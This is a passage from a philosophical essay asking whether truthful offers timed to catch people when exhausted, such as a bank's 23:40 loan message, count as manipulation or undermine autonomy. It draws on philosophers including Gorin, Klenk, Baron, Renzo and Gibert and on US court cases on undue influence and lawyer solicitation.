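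Gorin's own proposal, in the 2018 version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The person influenced may still reason well and even do the right thing. In the draft, Gorin describes an employee, Carlos, who has just had a worrying performance review. At the office party he tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, and it may well be true. But his praise doesn't depend on the merits of her work. He only wants her to like him, and would have said the same even if he had thought she had made a complete mess of it.

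Mara's experience differs between Exploiting and Needed, because she knows about the midnight fee only in Needed. To make her experience the same, suppose the £40 fee exists in both cases and she knows about it. One bank writes at 23:40 because the loan can still save her the fee. The other doesn't know about the fee and writes because strained people accept more readily. In both cases, Mara reads the same words in the same state, remembers the fee and takes the loan. She makes no mistake in either case, and she couldn't tell from anything she noticed which bank she was dealing with.

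Yet the banks would behave differently if the electricity company moved its deadline to five in the afternoon. The bank that wrote because of the fee would write earlier, while the other would still write at 23:40, when the loan could no longer help. Gorin calls it "normative luck" when a manipulated person does what she has reason to do. Mara was lucky that the hour when people are easiest to persuade was also one when she had good reason to borrow.

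If manipulation required an actual mistake, neither bank would have manipulated her. Noggle's 1996 account distinguishes the banks by what each was trying to do, but it counts the second bank as manipulative only if that bank was trying to cause an error. For Gorin, it is enough that the bank deliberately chose its method without regard to whether she had a reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are several notions of a reason, which is a difficulty for Gorin, Hanna and Renzo alike. Mara's situation as a whole gives her a reason to borrow, but the considerations she has in mind at 23:40 may not. If the bank's influence had tracked only the reasons she had in mind, she might have lost her flat. To track all her reasons, the bank would have to know about her life in detail, which would be troubling in its own way.

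### Carelessness and recklessness

Klenk avoids part of this difficulty by asking what the influencer's method shows the other person. In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), he gives the following definition. Someone aims to manipulate another person if and only if

1. he aims for her to do, think or feel something through some method, and
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for it.

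A manipulator typically thinks, though not necessarily consciously, that he would have chosen the method even if it had not shown his target any reasons. Klenk compares him to a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Just as a bullshitter sometimes tells the truth, a manipulator sometimes gives good reasons.

Caring whether the other person has reasons isn't enough to avoid manipulation. Parents may know that a small child has every reason to put on a coat, but use whatever trick gets the coat on. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects it is often permissible. So a manager who believed the loan would do Mara good, and wrote at 23:40 because tired people argue less, would also be manipulating her.

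For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it helps a person to act on them because she recognises them. This also raises a question about Needed, where Mara is as tired as in Exploiting and may be no better at recognising reasons. The bank can't wait until she is less tired, because the fee will have been charged by morning. But if it were free to change the message, it could put the midnight fee in the first line and make the offer as easy to decline as to accept. A bank that wrote in time to save her £40 but hoped she would be too tired to read the terms would still be careless in Klenk's sense.

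Marcia Baron reaches a similar view from the law's distinction between intending a harm and recklessly risking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as holding that manipulation may involve only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator intends to get the other person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He needn't intend to lead her astray, and he may not be aware of what he intends. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, though she would sincerely deny it. A lender might be equally sincere in calling its late-night offers a service.

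Baron also treats manipulativeness as a vice of going too far in influencing others. The opposite vice is doing too little, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home. On this view, a bank that knew about the midnight fee and kept quiet to avoid bothering a tired customer might be at fault too, although a bank owes its customers less than a host owes his friends. But going too far isn't always manipulation. Someone who keeps pressing sound arguments on a friend who has asked him to stop is going too far, but he is still arguing rather than manipulating.

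Chance is harder for these views to handle than it was for Noggle's. The bank never considered whether people could take in an offer at 23:40, which sounds careless. Chance probably isn't manipulation under Klenk's definition, which concerns the method by which the influencer hopes to get his way. The bank hopes to sell loans through the wording of its offer, not its timing. In Learned, the timing is part of the method, because the software kept that hour for its effect on acceptances. Chance may be manipulation on Baron's view, because sending loan offers at 23:40 without a second thought could be reckless if the bank knows that many of its customers are exhausted then.

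The table shows how each account would probably classify the five versions. It assumes that Mara borrows to avoid the fee in Needed, and that in the other four she accepts because she is too tired to compare the loan with instalments.

| Account | Chance | Exploiting | Needed | Disclosed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle, 1996: trying to lead her away from an ideal | no | yes | no | yes | no |
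| Noggle, 2025: inducing a mistake | yes, unless intention is required | yes | no | yes | yes, unless intention is required |
| Barnhill, draft version: intentionally making her fall short in a way that usually harms her interests | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hanna: intentionally using non-rational means that worsen her deliberation | no | yes | no | yes | unclear |
| Renzo: intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to reasons | no | yes | no | yes | no |
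| Gorin, 2018: deliberately failing to track reasons | no | yes | no | yes | probably |
| Klenk: not caring whether the method reveals reasons | probably not | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Baron: intent combined with recklessness | possibly | yes | no | yes | probably |

These philosophers disagree only about Chance and Learned, in which nobody meant to use Mara's tiredness. They agree about Disclosed, though their view conflicts with that of those who think manipulation must be hidden. The bank could object that its extra line proves it cares about Mara's reasons, since the line might prompt her to stop and think. If it does, and she then compares her options properly, she has made no mistake. But the bank could have written at noon if it wanted her to think it over, so the line doesn't prove that it cares about her reasons.

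### Honest advocates

Klenk's account, like Gorin's, may condemn people who do nothing worse than argue well for selfish reasons. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. He counts her as a manipulator. She resembles Gorin's candidate Green, who used popular causes to win power for an unpopular one, except that Klenk's politician needn't have a secret programme.

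A barrister might give the jury only sound arguments because she has found that they win cases. She would cry instead if that worked better, and she cares whether her method reveals reasons only as a way to win. By Klenk's definition, she is manipulating the jurors even though they reason well about her arguments, which most people would find strange.

Klenk can explain why some honest advocates aren't manipulators. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past. Klenk doesn't ask influencers to be unselfish, only to want to get their way by showing people their reasons. On this view, a salesman who wants his commission isn't manipulating anyone if he would refuse to get it by other means. This doesn't clear the barrister, who would be willing to use other means.

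However, the rules of the court might let the barrister pass Klenk's test, which in this paper is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. If the judge stops any speech that appeals only to the jurors' feelings, the barrister would have to choose a different method, so she passes while remaining just as cynical. Klenk might object that she still doesn't value reasons for their own sake, but it isn't clear why the jurors should mind. They need her arguments to depend on the merits of the case, and the judge can ensure that even if the barrister won't.

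Another solution is to count carelessness as manipulation only if it changes the method. The barrister's indifference doesn't change what the jurors hear, since a more principled colleague would have given the same speech. In Exploiting, by contrast, the bank's indifference explains why Mara is reading about a loan at 23:40 rather than at noon. This amendment seems sensible, but it implies that Carlos didn't manipulate his boss by being careless, since a sincere admirer would have given her the same compliment. We would have to object instead that he gave her a false impression of why he was praising her.

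### Mixed motives

Each of these definitions describes an influencer with one aim or one kind of disregard, so none directly settles whether a lender manipulates customers when it writes to them partly because they need money and partly because they are worn down.

We can partly separate the bank's motives by asking whether it would still write to a customer who was short of money but alert. Klenk's test suggests also asking whether it would write to one who was exhausted but had plenty of money. There are four possible combinations of answers to these two questions.

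| What the bank requires before it writes | Short of money but alert | Tired but not short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Need | writes | does not write |
| Tiredness | does not write | writes |
| Either one | writes | writes |
| Both together | does not write | does not write |

A bank that makes the offer to customers who need it, whether or not they are tired, is not using anyone's tiredness, even if it notices that tired customers accept more often and is glad of the extra business. The bank in Exploiting does use their tiredness, because it makes the offer to tired customers whether or not they need it, even if it tells itself that it is being helpful.

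The remaining two banks show why we need both questions. If we asked only whether a bank would write to someone who was alert, the bank that writes when either condition is met would pass, although it also sends loan offers to exhausted people who have no use for a loan. If we asked only whether a bank would write to someone without any need, which is roughly Klenk's test, the bank that requires both conditions would pass, because it never writes without a reason that the customer could recognise. But it leaves needy customers alone until they are too tired to think, which looks like a clear case of exploiting them. Klenk could reply that this bank waits for tiredness because tired people examine their reasons less, so it doesn't care about revealing those reasons. That is a fair reading of his definition, but the simple test doesn't capture it.

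Mara is short of money and tired, and her bank would have sent her a loan offer for either reason alone. The bank's policy is manipulative towards customers who are only tired. Mara's own complaint is weaker, because a bank that cared only about her need would have sent her the same offer at the same minute. She still has some complaint, because the bank would have used her exhaustion if it had found nothing else to use, and she might reasonably want to know that before borrowing from it again.

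It may be impossible to identify a single motive for the bank's timing. One manager may have proposed it because customers need money when a payment fails, and another may have approved it because late-night offers did so well. But we don't have to decide whose motive counts if we can see what the bank does when a payment fails at ten in the morning, when customers are just as short of money but better rested. A bank that responds to need would send them the offer straight away. If it waits until late evening instead, their need can't be the reason for the delay.

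## Whether accurate information under strain undermines autonomy

Most definitions of manipulation cover a bank that holds back its offers until its customers are worn out. It is less clear whether the bank also undermines their autonomy, because the message Mara read was true and she could have swiped it away instead of tapping "accept".

### A choice that is less her own

In a well-known statement of the charge, the philosopher Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation does not but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the loan case, the bank takes no option away from Mara and even adds one, so if it damages her autonomy, the damage must lie in how she decides.

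Raz's idea applies if we look at this one decision rather than at Mara's judgement in general, because the bank chose to have her make it when she was tired. "Perverts" may seem a strong word, though, since the bank didn't make her tired.

Many philosophers connect autonomy with critical reflection. Roughly, a choice is a person's own if she can examine the desire behind it and decide whether to act on it. She can't examine an influence she never notices. Mara does notice the offer, but at 23:40 she may lack the energy to examine the desire behind her choice. On these theories, the more strain impairs her reflection, the less the choice is her own, and the experiments suggest that the impairment is often modest.

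The bank has also affected Mara's exercise of autonomy only on this occasion, not her capacity for it, since she will be able to reflect as well as ever tomorrow. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means something far more drastic, such as reprogramming most of a person's mind, and philosophers usually think that this would take away the victim's freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether everyday manipulation does the same on a small scale, making its victim less free and perhaps less responsible for what she does. Few people have explored this question. Mara does seem slightly less responsible for her loan. A friend would blame her less for borrowing that night than for borrowing when she wasn't under strain, but nobody would deny that she took out the loan herself.

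A harder problem is that Mara's choice is no more autonomous in Chance than in Exploiting. A critic of the bank therefore has to object that it set out to get a less autonomous choice from her, not merely that she made one.

A less autonomous choice is also not always worse for a person's autonomy than the alternative. In Needed, a bank that said nothing until morning would spare Mara from deciding while tired, but she would have no chance to decide about the £40 fee.

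### Buss's two arguments

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate or deceive people "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first argument is that manipulators leave their victims able to choose. They usually count on this, because the plan works only if the victim makes the choice herself. The bank in Exploiting, for example, counts on Mara to choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply based on a broader idea of autonomy. False beliefs may leave a person's values and powers of reasoning intact, but they make her less able to achieve her ends, and it's plausible to call that a loss of autonomy. This reply works better for lies than for the loan offer, since Mara has no false beliefs about the loan. To extend it to her, we have to show that strain frustrated her ends in some other way. It did if she accepted the loan against her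 own judgement, and it probably did if she never compared her options. But if she weighed everything and still wanted the loan, strain didn't frustrate any of her ends, and Buss is right about her.

A better reply accepts Buss's premise but denies that her conclusion follows. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges work by triggering people's dispositions to decide by rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough, or doing nothing if you can't make an informed decision. These are often good rules, and a person who follows them is still reasoning well if she can drop them when she sees a better way to decide. She is guiding herself, which is one part of autonomy. But someone who designs nudges can exploit people's self-guidance to direct them towards his ends instead of theirs, which undermines other parts of their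 autonomy.

If Mara's rule is to do nothing when she can't think clearly, she ignores the offer, so receiving it late at night protects her. If her rule is to take the first option that is good enough, she may accept the loan because it comes at the top of the message, before the line about instalments. A bank that knew which rule its tired customers followed could arrange a true and complete message to suit that rule. The bank would be relying on Mara's self-guidance, as Buss says, but also on her being too tired to notice that following the rule was a mistake that night.

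Buss's second argument is that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation. She thinks manipulation and deception are common and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which may be impossible without them. People in love wait for a good moment to propose marriage, for instance, and most of us would want them to.

A defender of autonomy can answer that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would welcome are not the wrongful kinds. But he then has to explain why she would welcome some and reject others, and if the only reason is that some harm her, the explanation no longer depends on autonomy. For timing, autonomy can supply the reason. Suppose we asked Mara at noon which messages she would agree to receive. She might well agree to hear from the bank whenever a payment fails, in case she needs the money. She would hardly agree to hear from it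 whenever she is least able to say no, because she would be leaving her decisions to herself at her worst. She could object to this even if the loans were cheap, because her objection is about who decides and in what state.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues more generally against the link. He claims that every feature that might make manipulation wrong, including deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is missing from some cases of it, so manipulation as such isn't even pro tanto wrong. Even if he is right, this may not help the bank, because a feature missing from some cases may be present in Exploiting.

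### Three standards of autonomy

All this relies on a rather loose idea of what makes a choice someone's own. We can make that idea more precise in at least three ways.

- *Competence.* A choice is autonomous if the person could understand the offer, compare it with the alternatives and act on her conclusion when she chose.
- *Endorsement.* It is autonomous if she stands by it later, when she is rested and knows how it came about.
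- *Control.* It is autonomous if she had a say over the conditions in which she chose, including the hour and her own state.

To apply these to the loan case, assume that Mara can follow the message at 23:40 with some effort and that the offer stays open for a week. Assume also that she would have declined at noon in every version except Needed, and that she finds out the next day why the message came when it did. Endorsement has two columns because she can be glad of the loan and still resent how she came to take it, or regret the loan without resenting how she came to take it.

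| Version | Competent at 23:40 | Stands by the loan | Accepts how she came to take it | Who or what fixed the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | yes | no | yes, as bad luck | the bank's servers |
| Exploiting | yes | no | no | the bank, because of her state |
| Needed | yes | yes | yes | the midnight deadline |
| Disclosed | yes | no | unclear | the bank, because of her state, as it tells her |
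| Learned | yes | no | probably not | software, because of the acceptance figures |

Mara is equally competent in every row because competence depends only on her. A tired, annoyed adult can still understand a short loan offer. If we raised the standard enough for her to fail it, most of us would also fail it on most evenings, and other people could then overrule our decisions.

Chance and Exploiting don't differ in whether Mara stands by the loan, but they do differ in what she would think of the process. Learning that the bank was waiting for her to wear out would give her something to resent, whereas learning that its servers are quiet at 23:40 would not. Disclosed is unclear because she might blame herself for ignoring the warning, or might feel that it was no help because she was too tired to use it.

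Control also distinguishes Exploiting from Chance, provided we don't take it literally. Nobody controls all the conditions in which she makes decisions, and most of us buy things when the shops are open. A more reasonable reading requires that she can put off the decision without losing much, and that nobody else has picked her condition in order to change her answer. Mara can wait until noon in every case except Needed, so the bank in Exploiting violates only the second requirement.

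The standards also give different results for real people. A nurse who works late shifts might do her banking at midnight because it is her only quiet hour. She is as tired as Mara and might choose better at noon, but she picked the time herself, and a bank that made her wait until morning would reduce her control over her own affairs. Another customer might be so steady that tiredness makes no difference to his choices. He accepts a loan at 23:40, would have accepted it at noon and never regrets it. His choice easily meets the first two standards, but if the bank waited for his worst evening of the month, he could still object that it had tried to choose his state of mind for him.

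The control standard therefore comes closest to capturing the complaint against the bank, while the other two better describe what happened to Mara.

### When the influence produces the endorsement

Gorin retells a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about an academic called Beth, whose dean wishes she worked harder. The dean hires psychologists, who find out what motivates her and then brainwash her, replacing the values that held her back with those of a productive scholar. Gorin uses the story to show what it means to bypass someone's reasoning. It also shows how little later endorsement can prove. Beth would presumably say afterwards that she was happy with her new habits, because the psychologists replaced the values that might have made her object.

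True messages can do something similar, more slowly. Suppose a strict religious community visits people in the week after a funeral, because grieving people are more willing to join. Its members describe their beliefs and rules accurately. A widow joins, gives up most of her old friends, and a year later says that joining was the best decision of her life. She may be right, but she is judging by standards she learned from the community, and the friends who might have disagreed no longer visit. We can't tell from what she says whether her life is better or she has only lost the means to criticise it.

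The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes the same difficulty for AI systems meant to help people achieve their goals. People's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so it is hard to find a principled line between changing those goals in a good way, such as by giving counsel or information, and changing them by manipulation.

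One remedy would be to count only the standards the person had before anyone influenced her, but this would rule out most education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at self-criticism. When she later approves of the class, she is using abilities she acquired in it, and her opinion deserves more weight now than when she didn't want to go. It seems to matter less whether the influence produced her approval than whether it left her more or less able to withhold it. The student can now criticise the class and the teacher, whereas Beth can't criticise the dean's values because she has no others left.

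A single loan is unlikely to change Mara's values, so her opinion at noon is worth having. But if a bank wrote to her on every bad evening for two years, she might come to see borrowing as the normal response to a failed payment. She would then say she was satisfied in a customer survey, but her opinion would be less useful because the bank's messages had helped shape it.

### Influence that supports autonomy

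Strain can threaten to undo a judgement that a person has already made. In Gorin's example, a severely depressed patient has concluded after careful thought that she should choose a certain option, but she finds it hard to choose it while she is depressed. If her doctor frames the options in a way that makes this choice easier, the framing takes the place of the reasoning that her illness has disrupted.

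The patient's choice is barely her own by the standard of competence, but by the standard of endorsement it is more her own than the one she would have made without the doctor's help. The second claim holds only if the doctor has identified her judgement correctly. He has good evidence if she said in the spring that she would want this treatment. If he has inferred what she would want from what he would want, he is replacing her judgement with his own.

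In a second case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy rather than undermine it, and few people would say he acted wrongly on balance. Yet it seems he should have used an honest method if one was available, which suggests the manipulation was still pro tanto wrong.

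That is awkward for anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. They could insist that Irving did nothing wrong. Or they could say that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy that evening but increased it over her life as a whole, which would explain both reactions. The second answer won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even to increase it overall.

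The encyclopedia doesn't say what Irving's tactic was, and if he uses only true statements, a good deal depends on how he uses them. Suppose Tonya is most tempted late at night, when she is lonely, and Irving calls her then to remind her of what her partner did to her. He chooses that hour because of the temptation, and he would be glad to find her thinking clearly. It's hard to see any wrong here that her autonomy would have to outweigh. But suppose he waits until she is exhausted, because she argues less then, and goes through the same list. He now depends on her exhaustion, and we might wish he had found another way. In both cases he tells her the truth and wants for her what she wanted for herself.

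### Asking for messages in advance

Mara could arrange this kind of help herself. One quiet Sunday, she asks a budgeting app to message her whenever a payment fails after ten at night, and she writes the message: "Ring them in the morning. They take instalments." Like the bank's offer, the message reaches her when she is weak and because she is weak. But the app lets the judgment she made while thinking clearly influence her decision on a Tuesday night, when it otherwise would not.

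A person can even consent to someone exploiting her tiredness. Suppose a woman who is afraid of dentists asks her brother to raise the subject late in the evening, when she is too tired to invent excuses. He relies on her weakness as heavily as the bank relies on Mara's, and he would fail if she were rested. Some of the definitions may still count this as manipulation, but he doesn't seem to wrong her, since she asked him to use her weakness for a purpose of her own.

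Consent like this covers only what the person understood when she gave it. Mara's request to the app doesn't permit the bank to send loan offers at the same hour. A clause in her account terms that let the bank write "when our offers are most relevant" wouldn't permit it either, unless the bank also explained there that it finds them most relevant when she is worn out. She may also misjudge on Sunday how the messages will feel on Tuesday, because calm people are bad at predicting what they will want when they are upset. Her consent would therefore be stronger if the app asked her again after the first few messages.

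It is harder to say what the app should do if Mara tells it at 23:40 to stop. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be released. If Mara can cancel the arrangement at her weakest moment, it may fail when she needs it, but if she can't, the app is overruling a competent adult. For messages, the app can easily compromise by letting her dismiss any one of them at once but delaying cancellation of the whole arrangement until the next morning. The delay does her little harm, because an unwanted reminder takes only a few seconds to dismiss. An app that could block her payments would need much better grounds for ignoring her.

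Advance consent also differs from the warning in Disclosed, where the bank gives Mara its reason at 23:40, when she is least able to do anything about it. The bank could have asked her at noon whether she wanted such offers. If it expects most customers to refuse, that is good reason to think they would object to what it is doing.

### Using a person's agency

*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two kinds of reason why manipulation is wrong, and only one of them mentions autonomy. The Kantian reason is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are affected. In Exploiting, the choice Mara makes when tired displaces the one she would have made at noon, and she ends up £24 poorer.

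The welfarist reason is sound but incomplete, because Mara loses the same £24 in Chance. Noggle's recent theory, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, has a similar limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether it captures how people experience manipulation as a violation. Mara would be annoyed at her mistake, but angry if she learned that the bank had planned on it.

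The Kantian tradition can explain her anger. Kant held that we must not treat a person merely as a means, and on one reading this requires us to reason with people rather than influence them in other ways. That reading risks forbidding all appeals to feeling. Massimo Renzo's version avoids this. He argues that a manipulator leaves the other person's practical agency, her ability to act for reasons, intact and turns it against itself. The manipulator needs her to deliberate because he gets what he wants through her deliberation.

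In her first argument, Buss points out that the victim still makes her own choice. For Renzo, that choice is how the manipulator uses her. In Exploiting, the bank needs Mara to make the decision herself while she is too tired to make it well.

Every seller relies on customers' agency in some way, but a baker doesn't need their decisions to go wrong. Disclosed is no better than Exploiting by this standard, because you are still using someone even if you tell her so.

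Renzo thinks his account also covers manipulation for the victim's own good. If I manipulate you into achieving a goal you want to pursue, I have made your success my end, but I haven't left you free to choose whether to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes. This may sound strained in Tonya's case, since Irving's end is the one she chose for herself, but it explains why it matters whether she asked him. If she had said, "Don't let me go back, whatever I tell you", he would be carrying out her plan, and it would be hard to say he had imposed anything.

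### Whether the wrong lies in other rights

Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation has any wrong of its own. In her opening paragraphs, which appear on Soziopolis' contents page for the journal issue, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she rejects the "Reasoning View", which holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences a person's practical reasoning. She thinks this view rests on the mistaken idea that manipulating people is wrong when and because it stops them from acting autonomously. On her own "Reductive View", wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right against interference. People sometimes call these rights "autonomy rights", but she says they aren't rights to be able to act autonomously.

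Parmer (2024), in an unpublished reply titled *Manipulation in Work and Play*, supports this with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and, she thinks, does no wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for a sweater. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe until he tries something reckless. A negotiator persuades a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and Parmer thinks nobody owes him an apology.

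The last case, the hostage taker, proves little. As Parmer points out, nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is normally wrong. He has forfeited a protection that the rest of us still have. Parmer also doubts that the other tactics are as innocent as Gibert thinks. Even if they are, he argues, the conventions of competitive activities can make them permissible, because those conventions serve goods that the participants share. This seems right about the basketball player, whose opponent came to play a game in which people taunt each other. But it doesn't justify the bank's conduct, because Mara was paying an electricity bill and gains nothing from a convention that lets lenders wait for her to tire.

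For Gibert, then, the bank wrongs Mara only if it infringes some other right of hers. Using her payment records to time the offer may infringe a right to privacy. She could also object that the bank interrupted her late at night with an offer she hadn't asked for. Both are real complaints, but neither is quite the one we have been discussing, and the second is just as strong in Chance.

Suppose Mara's cousin is staying with her and wants to borrow £200. He knows she would say no if he asked at breakfast, so he waits until the evening, when the third payment from her savings app has failed and she has her head in her hands. He then asks politely, tells her truthfully what the money is for and when he can repay it, and says she is free to refuse. He has used no private records, and a guest may ask his host a question in the evening, but he still seems to have treated her badly.

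Gibert could reply that Mara has a right not to have her exhaustion exploited. She argues similarly about a case that Parmer discusses. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, and hopes he will wrongly conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, since Gibert offers no general theory of such rights and denies that people have a right against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that her view needs rights that we have independent reason to believe in. A right not to have one's exhaustion exploited seems more like part of a right against manipulation than an independent right.

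Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, and his own account is a more direct answer to the cousin. The cousin needed Mara to make a decision and to make it badly, and on Renzo's view that is enough to wrong her. Patricia Greenspan offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on measuring autonomy. She suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between two people. By that standard, the cousin may have behaved worse than the bank, because Mara let him into her home on the understanding that he was on her side.

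## How law and medicine treat truthful approaches to people under strain

Contract law has long given people something like a right not to have their exhaustion exploited, though philosophers disagree about whether such a right exists. A person can undo an agreement if the other side obtained it by undue influence, which in California includes taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness or distress. Other rules govern when lawyers may write to accident victims and when doctors should ask for consent. Few of these rules rely on a definition of manipulation, and several apply even if the approach is entirely truthful.

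### Forty hours without sleep

In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He resigned the next day. The California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) gives his account of why. He had been arrested, questioned and released on bail, and had not slept for forty hours, when the district's superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat. They said they were trying to help him, and that he should resign at once because there was no time to see a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he refused, but would keep it quiet if he resigned, so that he could still hope to teach elsewhere. The criminal case was dismissed in July, but the district would not take him back.

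The judges rejected most of Odorizzi's grounds for cancelling his resignation. The officials' threat wasn't duress, because they had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings. He hadn't alleged everything that fraud requires, and there was no mistake, because both sides knew the important facts. But he had described undue influence, which the judges defined as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". They said it doesn't require misrepresentation, and the weakness it works on can be brief. They ruled only that his story, if true, could justify cancelling the resignation, and left its truth to be decided at trial. The officials may also have been lying when they said they had his interests at heart, so the case isn't a pure example of truth-telling.

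Weakness is usually not enough without pressure. The judgment lists seven signs that persuasion has become excessive:

1. The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
3. One side insists on finishing at once.
4. It puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
5. Several people work on one person.
6. That person has no adviser of his own.
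7. The others tell him there is no time to consult one.

A court would look for several of these together. The judges didn't want to rescue people from every bad bargain, and gave the example of a woman who buys a dress on impulse from a saleswoman who has used all her wiles. She can't cancel the sale just because her best friend thinks the dress unfashionable.

Under this test, Mara in Exploiting probably couldn't cancel her loan. The hour was unusual and she had nobody to advise her, but the bank didn't hurry her or warn her against waiting. The doctrine protects people from someone who wears them down, and Mara was already worn down when the bank approached her.

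The judges also described how the officials could have behaved properly. They could have waited a day or two, called Odorizzi to the office during business hours, shown him the law on suspension, told him that the district planned to file charges and mentioned resignation as an alternative. They could then have let him get advice and think about it overnight. Most of what he needed to know is the same in both versions, which differ mainly in the hour, the place and how long he had to answer.

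*Moore v. Moore*, an older case, deals directly with motive. A man was shot dead and buried two days later. A day or two after the burial, four of his relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign her share of his estate over to his children from an earlier marriage. The court noted that the transfer could have waited for weeks without harming anyone. Since the relatives did not explain their hurry, it concluded that they had chosen the moment because she was more likely to give way then.

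If nothing would have been lost by waiting and the sender can't say why he didn't, his timing is evidence of a motive he hasn't admitted. This reasoning works less well against Mara's bank, which can answer that her payment had just failed. The court would have to ask whether that was the real reason, for instance by looking at what the bank does when payments fail in the morning.

### Lawyers and accident victims

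Lawyers who look for clients among the injured are in a similar position to Mara's bank, because the people they approach are in a bad state and may well need what they are selling. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), a lawyer heard about a car crash and offered to represent the driver, Carol McClintock, who was eighteen and in traction in hospital. Two days after she agreed to hire him, he brought her a contract giving him a third of whatever she recovered. In the meantime he had made an uninvited visit to her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, also eighteen, on the day she came home from hospital. In a conversation he secretly recorded, he told Holbert that the McClintocks' insurance might pay her up to $12,500. She said she didn't really understand what was going on, but answered "O.K." when he offered his services.

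The tip about the insurance was apparently correct, and the two women might not have known to ask about it. But Holbert's mother tried to call off the arrangement the next day, and Ohralik insisted that Holbert was bound by it. McClintock also dismissed him and settled her claim with another lawyer's help. She paid that lawyer $900, and Ohralik sued her and got $4,166.66.

The Court upheld his suspension without any finding that he had misled or harmed either woman. It reasoned that a lawyer who turns up in person can press for an answer on the spot, before the injured person has compared lawyers or talked to her family. Usually nobody else is present, and she may be too distressed to remember later what he said. Harm would therefore be very hard to prove, so a state may ban the approach in advance.

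The Ohio rules let Ohralik tell the women about the insurance but barred him from accepting paid work that resulted from his own unsolicited advice. This is a neat solution because a person under strain can still receive useful information, while the sender loses the reason to exploit her strain. A similar rule for banks would let Mara's bank tell her at 23:40 that the electricity company accepts instalments, but not let it sell her a loan as a result of that message. The drawback is that people may not bother to give advice they can't profit from. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that Ohralik deserved discipline, but pointed out that bans on solicitation keep information from the people least likely to know a lawyer or to realise they have a claim.

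Ten years later, in *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court took a different view of letters. A lawyer wanted to write to people facing foreclosure to say that federal law might let them keep their homes and urge them to "Call NOW, don't wait." Kentucky's advertising commission didn't find the letter false or misleading, but the state's highest court still banned such letters, partly because someone about to lose his home may feel overwhelmed and judge badly.

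The justices answered that he would be just as overwhelmed if he read a newspaper advertisement, which the state couldn't ban. They cared about whether the way of communicating let a lawyer exploit his condition. He could put a letter aside, which he couldn't do with a lawyer at his bedside. The state also couldn't ban a letter merely because it reached the people it would interest most.

By this reasoning, a message on a phone seems like a letter because Mara can swipe it away, but she can also read the offer and borrow the money in the same minute. The man in foreclosure could reach the lawyer only between 8:30 and 5:00, so if he opened the letter at midnight, he couldn't agree to a contract before morning. Being able to put a letter in a drawer protected people partly because accepting the offer took some effort, and banking apps have removed most of that effort.

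### Thirty days of silence

Florida later tried a narrower rule that barred lawyers, for thirty days after an accident, from writing to victims or their relatives to offer their services. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995). Truthful advertising has some constitutional protection in the United States, so the state needed a substantial interest, evidence that the rule directly served that interest, and a narrowly drawn rule.

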